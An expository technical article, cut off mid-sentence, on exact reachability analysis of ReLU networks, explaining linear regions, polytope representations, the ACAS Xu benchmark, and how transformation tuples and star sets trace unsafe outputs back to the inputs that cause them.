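# Set Representations for Tracing Neural Network Outputs to Linear Regions and Unsafe Inputs

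## What are reachable sets and linear regions?

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes all the outputs the network can produce when its input ranges over a given set. It is mainly used to check safety. If none of those outputs falls in a forbidden set, the network is safe for every input in the given set. The computation can be exact for networks built from piecewise-linear units. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces and computes one affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each, so its outputs form a union of simple sets, one per piece. An algorithm that records which piece produced which output set can also trace a forbidden output back to the inputs that cause it. Most of the field's vocabulary is settled, but papers use one central term, "linear region", in conflicting senses.

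### Networks and activation patterns

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, a ReLU neuron is on and returns z. Otherwise it is off and returns 0. The output layer often has no ReLU and applies only the affine map Wx + b.

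The activation pattern of an input is a list with one entry per ReLU neuron, 1 if the input turns the neuron on and 0 if not. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count a neuron whose z is exactly zero as off. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, do the same in what they call an indicator vector.

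Fix a pattern, and the network loses its non-linearity. An on neuron multiplies z by 1 and an off neuron multiplies it by 0, so a whole layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D with the pattern's ones and zeros on its diagonal. Suppose the values entering the ReLUs of some layer are Mx + c, where x is the input to the network. The values leaving them are then DMx + Dc, and the values entering the next layer's ReLUs are

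M′x + c′, where M′ = WDM and c′ = WDc + b,

with W and b taken from that next layer. Start with the first layer's own weights and biases, repeat the step up to the output, and the result is one affine function of x.

The inputs with a given pattern are exactly the solutions of a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. A neuron is on when its row of Mx + c is positive and off when the row is at most zero, and both conditions are linear inequalities in x. The formula for a deep layer holds only if the earlier neurons follow the pattern, which the earlier layers' inequalities guarantee. Stargalla and colleagues give a short proof by induction. For some patterns, the inequalities have no solution. For example, no input x can turn on both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

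An input piece is the part of the given input set that shares one activation pattern. If the input set is a polytope (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities), then so is each piece, except that strict inequalities exclude parts of the boundary. Algorithms ignore this exception. For example, *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) splits a set using "≥ 0" on one side and "≤ 0" on the other, so neighbouring pieces both include their common boundary. This overlap is harmless because the network is continuous, so the two pieces' affine functions agree there.

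The boundary along which a first-layer neuron switches is a hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for almost all weights, a deeper neuron's boundary is a "bent" hyperplane. It is flat within each piece created by the preceding layers and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron.

### Why a piece is not always a linear region

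Two pieces with different patterns can carry the same affine function. The smallest example has one input and two neurons:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

For positive x, only the first neuron is on, and the output is x. For negative x, only the second is on, and the output is −(−x) = x. Both patterns therefore give the same affine function. A third pattern, with both neurons off, occurs only at x = 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a network of this kind, with two hidden neurons and an output that always equals its input, as the running example for its verification algorithm.

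Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions. An activation region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, and it is always convex. Linear regions are the connected pieces of input space left after removing every point where the network's gradient is discontinuous, and they need not be convex. Up to boundaries, every linear region is a union of activation regions, so there are at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Activation regions merge into one linear region when every ReLU in a layer is off, or when the weights happen to give two neighbouring regions the same function. For generic weights, most activation regions have different gradients, so the two counts are close.

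Even this pair of definitions does not exhaust the literature. Stargalla and colleagues found six that are in common use and not equivalent. In an order in which the number of regions can only fall or stay the same, they are:

- activation regions, including those that are only a line or a point;
- full-dimensional activation regions;
- the smallest number of convex polyhedra, fitting together face to face, on each of which the function is affine;
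- maximal open connected sets on which it is affine;
- maximal closed connected sets on which it is affine;
- maximal sets on which it is affine, connected or not.

Their example is a six-neuron network that computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). It has seven activation regions, five of them full-dimensional. Four convex polyhedra are enough to cover the plane, and the last three definitions each give three regions. The count drops from four to three because the network computes −x₂ wherever x₂ ≤ max(0, x₁), and this set is connected but not convex. The authors don't recommend one definition over the others and ask only that researchers state which one they use.

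Papers on reachability usually call each convex piece a linear region. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines a linear region as a maximal convex subset of the input set on which the network is linear, and equates the number of output sets its method computes with the number of linear regions. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) repeats the definition. Taken literally, the definition does not quite fit these methods, which enumerate input pieces, one per activation pattern. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the maximal convex subset is the entire line, but an algorithm that splits at every switching neuron cuts the line at zero and returns two output sets. The extra cuts do not change the result of a safety analysis, because the union of the output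 sets stays the same, but they matter when comparing region counts across papers.

### Reachable sets and safety properties

Write N for the function that the network computes and I for the input set. The reachable set is R = {N(x) : x ∈ I}. If the input pieces are P₁, …, Pₘ, and the network computes Mⱼx + cⱼ on piece Pⱼ, then

R = (M₁P₁ + c₁) ∪ (M₂P₂ + c₂) ∪ … ∪ (MₘPₘ + cₘ).

An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope, so R is a finite union of polytopes. This union is often not convex, even when I is a box. For a network with n neurons, it could contain up to 2ⁿ polytopes, but it usually contains far fewer.

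A safety property consists of an input set I and an unsafe set U of outputs. The network satisfies the property if R and U have no point in common. Bak and colleagues assume that linear inequalities define both I and U, which keeps every step within the geometry of polytopes. Xiang and colleagues instead start from a safe region and require R to stay inside it. The two formulations are interchangeable with a little extra work. The outside of a polytope is a union of half-spaces, one for each of its inequalities, so requiring the output to stay inside a polytope means checking each half-space as a separate unsafe set.

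Verification in this sense is a yes-or-no question, and a single counterexample is enough to answer no. The unsafe input region is the set of all counterexamples, meaning every input in I whose output lies in U. Computing it requires the record of which piece produced which part of R.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, each between −1 and 1, so that the input set is the square [−1, 1]². The network has two hidden neurons and two outputs:

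h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

Outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe.

The first neuron switches on or off along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second along x₁ − x₂ = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles that meet at the origin, one for each on/off pattern. On each triangle, the neurons that are off output zero, so only the others contribute to the map. With both on, y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. With only h₁ on, both outputs equal x₁ + x₂.

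| Neurons on | Inequalities | Corners of the piece | (y₁, y₂) | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2x₁, 2x₂) | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2) |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, −2) |
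| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | the point (0, 0) |

The four affine functions all differ, so here the pieces coincide with the linear regions under any of the six definitions. Their images overlap, however, because both segments are edges of the triangle and the point is one of its corners. The reachable set, as a set of points, is therefore just the triangle, and three quarters of the input square adds no new points to it.

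They do matter for tracing outputs back to inputs. The output (1, 1) comes from every point on the segment between (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), where only h₁ is on, and the output (0, 0) comes from the entire left-hand triangle. These inputs can't be recovered from the outline of the reachable set alone. The network violates the safety property because y₁ goes up to 2 on the reachable set, and three of the network's four pieces contain inputs that violate it.

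### Two ways to store a polytope

A program can store a polytope as a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b, called the half-space representation, or as a list of its corner points, called the vertex representation. In the vertex representation, the polytope is the set of all weighted averages of the corners. For the square, each list has four entries, but in higher dimensions their lengths can differ greatly. A box in five dimensions has 10 inequalities and 32 corners, and a box in fifty dimensions has 100 inequalities and about 10¹⁵ corners.

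The two forms also make different operations easy. In half-space form, one can cut a polytope with a hyperplane by appending an inequality, while in vertex form, one can apply an affine map by mapping the corners and dropping any that are no longer extreme. A ReLU network needs both operations at every layer. Bak and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient general way to apply an affine map to a half-space polytope in high dimensions, and Yang and colleagues describe an early exact method that kept converting between the two forms for this reason. The method was slow because both conversions, to vertex form (vertex enumeration) and back to half-space form (facet enumeration), are hard computational problems.

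Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, handles much of the remaining work. Its solvers are mature and fast. They can detect that a piece is empty because its inequalities have no solution. They can also find the smallest and largest values of z for a neuron over a set. If the smallest is negative and the largest positive, the set must be split along the hyperplane z = 0. In the example, x₁ + x₂ runs from −2 to 2 over the square, so the first neuron requires a split. On the half where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ still runs from −2 at the corner (−1, 1) to 2 at (1, −1), so the second neuron requires another. If the corners are known, no solver is necessary, because a linear function on a polytope takes its extreme values at corners.

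### Exact and approximate sets

A method is exact if it computes R itself. Exact analysis can require a great many pieces, and Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so many tools compute an approximation of R instead.

An over-approximation contains R and may contain more. If it does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does R, and the network is safe. If it does intersect the unsafe set, the network may be safe or unsafe. In the example, the smallest box around the reachable triangle is 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2. Suppose the unsafe outputs were those with y₁ ≤ 0.5 and y₂ ≥ 1. The box would give a false alarm, because it contains unsafe points such as (0, 1), while the triangle contains none because y₂ never exceeds y₁ on it.

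An under-approximation lies inside R and may miss part of it. Finding an unsafe point in it proves a violation, but finding none does not prove that the network is safe. The most common example is the set of outputs from a finite sample of inputs. Yang and colleagues tested their code by plotting the outputs of 2,000 random inputs over the reachable set it had computed for a collision-avoidance network. Every point fell on or inside the set, which is reasonable evidence that the set is not too small, but an over-approximation would have passed the same test.

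Calling a computation "exact" also assumes exact arithmetic, which most programs do not use. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in floating point, periodically corrected the rounding error, and acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. The difficulty remains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report by the organisers of an annual contest between verification tools, describes new rules for counterexamples very near the boundary of the unsafe set. A tool now earns full points for a counterexample whose output meets the constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample cannot count as proof that another tool's "safe" verdict was wrong.

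### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Researchers who work on exact methods share a benchmark based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues advice on horizontal turns. Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark for verification in 2017. The system's logic began as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so they may give bad advice where the table gave good advice. Researchers use the benchmark to check whether they do.

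Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of two quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, both rounded to a few fixed values. The five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for clear-of-conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The advice is the option with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 ReLUs in all. An input piece is therefore a polytope in only five dimensions, but defining it may take up to 300 inequalities in addition to the bounds on the inputs.

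The networks come with ten properties. Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Property 2 covers similar situations and requires that clear-of-conflict never have the highest score, so its unsafe set contains the outputs where that score is at least as large as each of the other four. Properties 3 and 4 require that the network never advise clear-of-conflict when an intruder is directly ahead. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network. Property 5, for example, requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Its unsafe set is a union of four half-spaces, one for each other advisory that might score lower than "strong right". Because properties 1 and 2 share their reachable sets, Yang and colleagues could compute those sets once and check both properties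 against them.

A network can be judged unsafe here without endangering the aircraft. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violate property 2. They later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that last advised a turn may rank clear-of-conflict last even when the intruder is far away. By contrast, the violation they found of property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain the network.

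The verdicts have also needed checking. When Yang and colleagues reran Reluplex, the solver reported that one network violated property 2, but the output it gave had a clear-of-conflict score that was the lowest of the five, which the property allows.

The original study checked some of the first four properties on only part of the networks. Later work checks all four on all 45 networks, for 180 instances, and the other six properties add six more. Ladner and colleagues kept all 186 instances in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The first verification runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

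## How is an unsafe output traced back to the inputs that cause it?

An exact layer-by-layer method passes sets of points through the network and splits a set in two whenever a neuron is on for some of its points and off for others. To trace an unsafe output back, a program must also store, for each set, the piece of the input that maps to it and the affine function that does the mapping. Some early methods stored neither, so they could show that a network was unsafe but could not find all the inputs responsible. A program that stores both can find the unsafe inputs in each piece with one substitution, by putting the affine function in place of the output in the conditions that define an unsafe output.

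### The polyhedron method of 2017

Xiang and colleagues compute the reachable set of a layer by trying every on/off pattern its neurons could have. The input to the layer is a union of polytopes, each written in half-space form as a list of linear inequalities. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns. For each pattern, the method adds the matching inequalities, one per neuron, to each polytope's list. If no point satisfies the whole list, the method drops that pattern for that polytope. Otherwise it applies the layer's affine map, sets the coordinates of the off neurons to zero, and passes the result to the next layer.

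The paper's formulas omit the zeroing step for patterns with some neurons on and some off, so an implementation needs to add it. In the two-neuron example, the piece with only h₁ on has the corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its image in the hidden layer should be the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), but the formula as written gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, −2), which includes negative values of h₂. A figure in the same paper shows the step correctly. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) includes the step in one equation but omits it from the formulas its algorithm uses.

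The 2017 test case was a network with random weights, three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, with every input between −1 and 1. Its 49 ReLUs allow at most 2⁴⁹ patterns, more than 500 trillion. The reachable set was a union of 1,250 polytopes. The first layer produced 20 of a possible 128, and the number grew in later layers. The computation took 1,238 seconds, or 705 seconds on four cores. When the network was run on a grid of inputs as a check, all 8,000 outputs fell inside the computed set, which suggests that the code does include the missing step.

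Trying every pattern works for seven neurons, where each incoming polytope requires 128 trials. A hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and therefore about 10¹⁵ patterns, too many to try even for a single polytope.

### One neuron at a time

In 2019, Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, got around this by handling the neurons of a layer one after another. In outline, every layer-by-layer exact method now does the same:

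1. Apply the layer's affine map to the set.
2. Take the first neuron and find the smallest and largest values of its coordinate over the set.
3. If the smallest value is at least zero, leave the set alone. If the largest is at most zero, set the coordinate to zero everywhere in the set.
4. If the set straddles zero, split it along the hyperplane where the coordinate is zero. Keep the positive half as it is, and set the coordinate to zero in the negative half.
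5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next neuron, on every set that now exists, and go on to the next layer when the neurons run out.

The method processes only the activation patterns that some input produces, so the work depends on the actual number of pieces rather than the possible number. Processing the neurons within a layer in a different order changes the intermediate sets but not the final ones, because setting one coordinate to zero does not change the others. The sets are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time.

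This made analyzing the ACAS Xu networks feasible, though slow. Tran and colleagues checked five of them against properties 3 and 4 in six runs on a four-core computer. The fastest run took 249 seconds and produced 16 polytopes, and the slowest took 4,636 seconds and produced 345. Comparing the finished sets with the unsafe set never took more than three seconds. In their experience, the last two layers usually account for more than half of the time, because by then there are many polytopes, each with a long list of inequalities.

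Yang and colleagues say the 2017 method is slow because it solves linear programs to check each split and constantly switches between half-space and vertex form. Both the 2017 and 2019 methods store a set in the coordinates of the current layer. This makes splits easy. The affine map is also easy if W is invertible, because one can substitute x = W⁻¹(y − b) into the inequalities. But setting a coordinate to zero is never invertible, and a weight matrix may not be either. After a step that isn't invertible, the new inequalities have to describe all points y that some x in the old polytope maps to. The usual way to find them is to list the old polytope's corners, map each one, and compute the inequalities from the new corners.

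It is partly unknown how hard this is in theory. *On Computing the Shadows and Slices of Polytopes* (2008) links computing projections to listing corners, and notes that a long history of research had given little insight into the complexity of listing corners. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists the opposite conversion, from corners to inequalities, as open in general. For two special classes, it can be done in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. One is simple polytopes, in which each corner lies on only as many facets as the polytope has dimensions. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) states that the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but polynomial time on many classes that arise in practice. A single conversion may therefore be fast. But the polyhedron method needs conversions for many polytopes across many layers, and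 in an ACAS Xu network it works in 50 coordinates even though the input has only five.

### Why the output sets are not enough

The output sets are enough to decide whether the network is safe, but not to determine which inputs are unsafe. In the two-neuron example, the piece with only h₁ on maps to an edge of the large output triangle, so a plain union of the output sets doesn't show that piece separately.

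The output (1.6, 1.6) is unsafe because y₁ ≥ 1.5. On the piece with both neurons on, the equation (2x₁, 2x₂) = (1.6, 1.6) has one solution, (0.8, 0.8). On the piece with only h₁ on, the solutions of x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 form the segment from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.6, 1). A program that kept only the triangle and inverted its map would find (0.8, 0.8) and miss the rest of the segment.

The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues discards pieces in this way to keep the number of polytopes down. After each split, it checks whether the flattened negative half lies inside the positive half, and deletes it if it does. In the coordinates (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) that enter the two ReLUs, the input square becomes a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first split leaves the right half of the diamond unchanged and flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). That segment is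 an edge of the right half, so the algorithm deletes it, and with it every input for which x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The second split removes the piece with only h₁ on in the same way. A single triangle remains, and the output layer maps it onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2), which is the correct reachable set. Deleting pieces is sensible if only the safety verdict matters, but for tracing back it loses three of the four pieces, two of which contain unsafe inputs.

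### Storing the map with the piece

Yang and colleagues solved the problem in 2020 with what they call a transformation tuple, written ⟨P, M, d⟩. P is a polytope in the input space, M is a matrix and d is a vector, and the set at the current layer is

S = MP + d = {Mx + d : x ∈ P}.

The computation starts with one tuple, in which P is the whole input set, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. Each operation of the general algorithm has a matching update. Eᵢ is the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by 0, so multiplying by Eᵢ sets the i-th coordinate to zero.

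| Operation | New tuple or tuples |
|---|---|
| Affine map with weights W and biases b | ⟨P, WM, Wd + b⟩ |
| Neuron i is on throughout P | ⟨P, M, d⟩ |
| Neuron i is off throughout P | ⟨P, EᵢM, Eᵢd⟩ |
| Neuron i switches inside P | ⟨P⁺, M, d⟩ and ⟨P⁻, EᵢM, Eᵢd⟩ |

For the last row, the algorithm needs to know where in the input space the neuron switches. Any hyperplane in the coordinates of the current layer has the form aᵀy + c = 0, where a is a vector and c is a number. Substituting y = Mx + d gives

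(aᵀM)x + (aᵀd + c) = 0,

which is a hyperplane in the input space. For neuron i, the vector a has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and c is 0. The equation then says that the i-th row of M times x, plus the i-th entry of d, equals zero. P⁺ is the part of P where this expression is at least zero, and P⁻ is the part where it is at most zero.

In this scheme, affine maps change only M and d, and cuts are the only operation on P. Each cut adds one inequality to P's half-space form, so the scheme avoids projections and the slow conversions they required. Yang and colleagues store P as a face lattice, which lets them find the cuts without linear programs. Star sets arrange much the same information differently. The extra storage is small. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, M is a 50 × 5 matrix and d has 50 entries, for a total of 300 numbers. At the output, M and d together contain only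 30.

M and d differ from piece to piece, so the same deep neuron gives a different hyperplane on each. Together, these flat parts make up the bent boundaries that Hanin and Rolnick described.

Other work uses the same record for other purposes. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a recursive algorithm that converts a network into a list of regions, each with its linear function. The algorithm adds half-spaces in the input space one by one and passes the linear functions from layer to layer through to the last. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the pairing of reachable outputs with their input regions as the basis for automatic safety checks.

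The pairing is also useful when a network controls a machine. In the setting Xiang and colleagues studied in 2018, a system in state x moves at the next time step to Ax + Bu, where u is the network's output for x. On a piece with tuple ⟨P, M, d⟩, the next state is (A + BM)x + Bd, which is an affine function of x. With only the set of possible outputs, one would have to combine every state in P with every output in MP + d, including pairs that never occur together, and the resulting set could include next states that the system cannot reach.

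### From an unsafe output back to the input

Suppose first that the unsafe set U is a single half-space, aᵀy + c ≤ 0. On a piece P with matrix M and vector d, the output is y = Mx + d, so the condition becomes

(aᵀM)x + (aᵀd + c) ≤ 0.

This is one linear inequality on the input. Adding it to the inequalities that define P gives the unsafe part of P, which is again a polytope and may be empty. If several inequalities define U, each gives an inequality on the input, and the unsafe part of P is the set of points in P that satisfy them all. If U is a union, as for property 5 of ACAS Xu, one traces each member back separately and takes the union of the results.

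Together, the unsafe parts of all the pieces are exactly the unsafe input region. The proof relies on the fact that, at every stage of the computation, the pieces cover the input set I, and that for every x in a piece whose tuple contains matrix M and vector d, the network has so far computed Mx + d from x.

This is true at the start, when the only piece is I and Mx + d = x. An affine step turns Mx + d into W(Mx + d) + b, which equals (WM)x + (Wd + b), matching the updated tuple. A ReLU step for neuron i keeps the i-th entry where it is positive and sets it to zero where it is negative, and the update does the same on the matching part of P. A split loses no inputs, because P⁺ and P⁻ together make up P. Inputs where the entry is zero belong to both P⁺ and P⁻, but the two tuples agree there because setting zero to zero changes nothing.

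So after the last layer, N(x) = Mx + d on every piece. The traced inequality is therefore equivalent to aᵀN(x) + c ≤ 0 on that piece, and the unsafe part of the piece contains exactly its unsafe inputs. Because the pieces cover I, their unsafe parts together contain every unsafe input in I. With several inequalities, the same argument applies to each.

Deleting a piece, as the 2019 algorithm does, breaks the first half of the proof, because the remaining pieces no longer cover I and may leave out unsafe inputs. Replacing the exact output set with a larger one breaks the second half, because an unsafe point in the larger set may not be the output of any input.

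Tracing back an unsafe output is the same operation as processing one more neuron. A neuron that computed aᵀy + c from the outputs would switch between active and inactive at the boundary of the unsafe half-space, so the algorithm would split each piece along that boundary. Yang and colleagues therefore reuse their splitting routine for this step and keep the halves where aᵀy + c is negative.

They suggest first testing whether a piece is unsafe by checking if any of its corners lies in all the traced half-spaces. With one half-space this test is exact, because a linear function takes its smallest value over a polytope at a corner. With several, it can miss a violation. For example, a small unsafe box in the middle of a triangle contains none of the triangle's corners. The reliable procedure is to cut the piece with each half-space in turn and check whether anything is left.

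### The unsafe region of the example

In the two-neuron network, all biases are zero, so d stays zero throughout and only P and M change. The first layer turns the identity matrix into

M = [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first row gives the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 0, which splits the square along a diagonal. On the half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first row of M becomes (0, 0). The second row, (1, −1), then splits each half along x₁ − x₂ = 0, and on the parts where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 the second row becomes zero. That leaves four tuples, and the output layer multiplies each of their matrices by [1 1; 1 −1].

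The unsafe condition y₁ ≥ 1.5 has the form aᵀy + c ≤ 0 with a = (−1, 0) and c = 1.5. Only the first row of M, written m₁, enters aᵀM, so the traced inequality is m₁x ≥ 1.5.

| Neurons on | M at the output | Traced inequality | Corners of the unsafe part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | [2 0; 0 2] | 2x₁ ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.75, −0.75) | 0.4375 |
| h₁ only | [1 1; 1 1] | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 0.0625 |
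| h₂ only | [1 −1; −1 1] | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1), (0.5, −1) | 0.0625 |
| neither | [0 0; 0 0] | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none | 0 |

The first unsafe part is a trapezoid whose parallel sides have lengths 1.5 and 2 and lie 0.25 apart, so its area is 0.4375. Each of the two triangles has a base of 0.5 on the edge of the square and a height of 0.25, so its area is 0.0625. The unsafe parts have a total area of 0.5625, which is 14.1% of the input square's area of 4.

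The three polygons share edges and form one region along the right side of the square, with a point reaching inwards along the top edge and another along the bottom. The region is not convex, because it contains (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0), which gives y₁ = 1 and is safe. A program that kept only the large output triangle and its map would find only the trapezoid and miss 22% of the unsafe region's area (0.125 of 0.5625), including the input (0.6, 1), whose output is (1.6, 1.6).

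### An ACAS Xu network with 104 unsafe polytopes

For a trained network the arithmetic is the same, with more pieces and more dimensions. Under property 2 of ACAS Xu, with the clear-of-conflict score as y₁, an output is unsafe if y₂ ≤ y₁, y₃ ≤ y₁, y₄ ≤ y₁ and y₅ ≤ y₁. For each of these, a has a 1 in the place of the other advisory and a −1 in the first place, and c is zero. Traced back to a piece, the condition on y₂ reads

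(m₂ − m₁)x + (d₂ − d₁) ≤ 0,

where m₁ and m₂ are the first two rows of M, and the other three conditions have the same form. The unsafe part of each piece is the polytope that remains after these four cuts.

Yang and colleagues did this for N₁,₂, one of the 45 networks, and found that the inputs violating property 2 are exactly those in a union of 104 polytopes in the five-dimensional input space. All other inputs in the given set satisfy the property. The number of polytopes does not measure how much of the input set is unsafe. It can also exceed the number of separate unsafe regions, since neighbouring polytopes can join into one region, as the three polygons in the example do.

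Computing the pieces takes almost all of the time. Yang and colleagues took 31,312 seconds on eight processors to compute the reachable sets and check property 1 on all 45 networks. They reused those sets to check property 2, which took 255 seconds in total, or under six seconds per network. They found 39 networks unsafe and 6 safe. ReluVal, a tool that bounds outputs with interval arithmetic and repeatedly subdivides the input set, gave the same counts.

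That agreement supports the verdicts but does not test the 104 polytopes, since ReluVal looks for a single violation and does not compute a region. One could test the polytopes directly by sampling inputs from the given set, running the network on each, and checking whether the unsafe outputs come from exactly the inputs inside the polytopes. An unsafe output from an input outside all of them would mean the program had lost a piece, and a safe output from an input inside one would suggest a wrong matrix or vector.

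Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues later built the computation of exact unsafe input regions into Veritex, a tool that also retrains networks to remove the violations (*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*).

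## How do star sets keep the link to the input?

A star set holds the same information as the transformation tuple, which consists of a polytope, a matrix and a vector. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, adopted star sets from the verification of linear dynamical systems in 2019, a year before the tuple appeared. The aim was mainly speed, because affine maps take much less computation on a star than on a polyhedron. The same structure also gives the complete unsafe input region with hardly any extra computation.

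### Definition and exact operations

A star set, or star, is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a vector with one entry per neuron of the current layer. The columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors. P is a polytope of coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ), given by linear constraints Cα ≤ d. The star represents the set

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

If the constraints only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope, which is always symmetric about its centre. With general constraints it can be any polytope, including a triangle. The polytope Ax ≤ b is the star with c equal to zero, V equal to the identity matrix, and constraints Aα ≤ b.

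An exact analysis needs the following operations. As before, Eᵢ is the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by 0.

| Operation | New star or stars |
|---|---|
| Affine map with weights W and biases b | ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩ |
| Intersection with the half-space hᵀx ≤ g | ⟨c, V, P′⟩, where P′ is P with the extra constraint (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc |
| ReLU, neuron i on throughout the star | ⟨c, V, P⟩ |
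| ReLU, neuron i off throughout the star | ⟨Eᵢc, EᵢV, P⟩ |
| ReLU, neuron i switches inside the star | ⟨c, V, P⁺⟩ and ⟨Eᵢc, EᵢV, P⁻⟩ |

The first two formulas come from substituting c + Vα for x, as with the tuple. The affine map does not change the constraints.

In the ReLU step, the value entering neuron i is c[i] + V[i]α, where c[i] is the i-th entry of c and V[i] is the i-th row of V. As before, P⁺ is the part of P where this value is at least zero, and P⁻ is the part where it is at most zero. On P⁻, where the neuron is off, multiplying by Eᵢ sets c[i] and V[i] to zero.

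Tran and colleagues built the algorithm into NNV, a MATLAB tool that the VeriVITAL group at Vanderbilt University still develops. The tool's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, describes the off side as setting a generator column to zero, whereas the formula of Tran and colleagues sets a row to zero. Read literally, the documentation is wrong, because a column of V holds the effect of one coefficient on every neuron, so clearing it would change the whole layer.

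A star is empty exactly when P is empty, which one linear program can decide.

### Why the coefficients still identify the input

None of these operations adds a coefficient, removes one or changes what it stands for. If c starts at zero and V at the identity, then α is the input x, and it is still the input x at the last layer. Every constraint that a split adds to P is therefore a constraint on the input, and the P of an output star is the input piece that produced it. V and c at the output are the affine function on that piece. They correspond to M and d in the transformation tuple. (The d in Cα ≤ d is something else, the right-hand side of the constraints that define P.)

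A program may also start from a differently scaled star. For example, it can store an input that ranges from 100 to 300 as 200 + 100α, with α between −1 and 1. If the unsafe constraint is α ≥ 0.5, the unsafe inputs range from 250 to 300. The program has to keep the centre and basis of the original input star to convert α back to input values.

Tran and colleagues put this into a theorem. Let ⟨c, V, P⟩ be the input star and ⟨cⱼ, Vⱼ, Pⱼ⟩, for j from 1 to k, the output stars. Intersect each output star with the unsafe set U. By the half-space rule this changes only the constraints, from Pⱼ to some P̄ⱼ. The network is safe if and only if every P̄ⱼ is empty. If it is not safe, the set of all inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, which they call the complete counter input set, is

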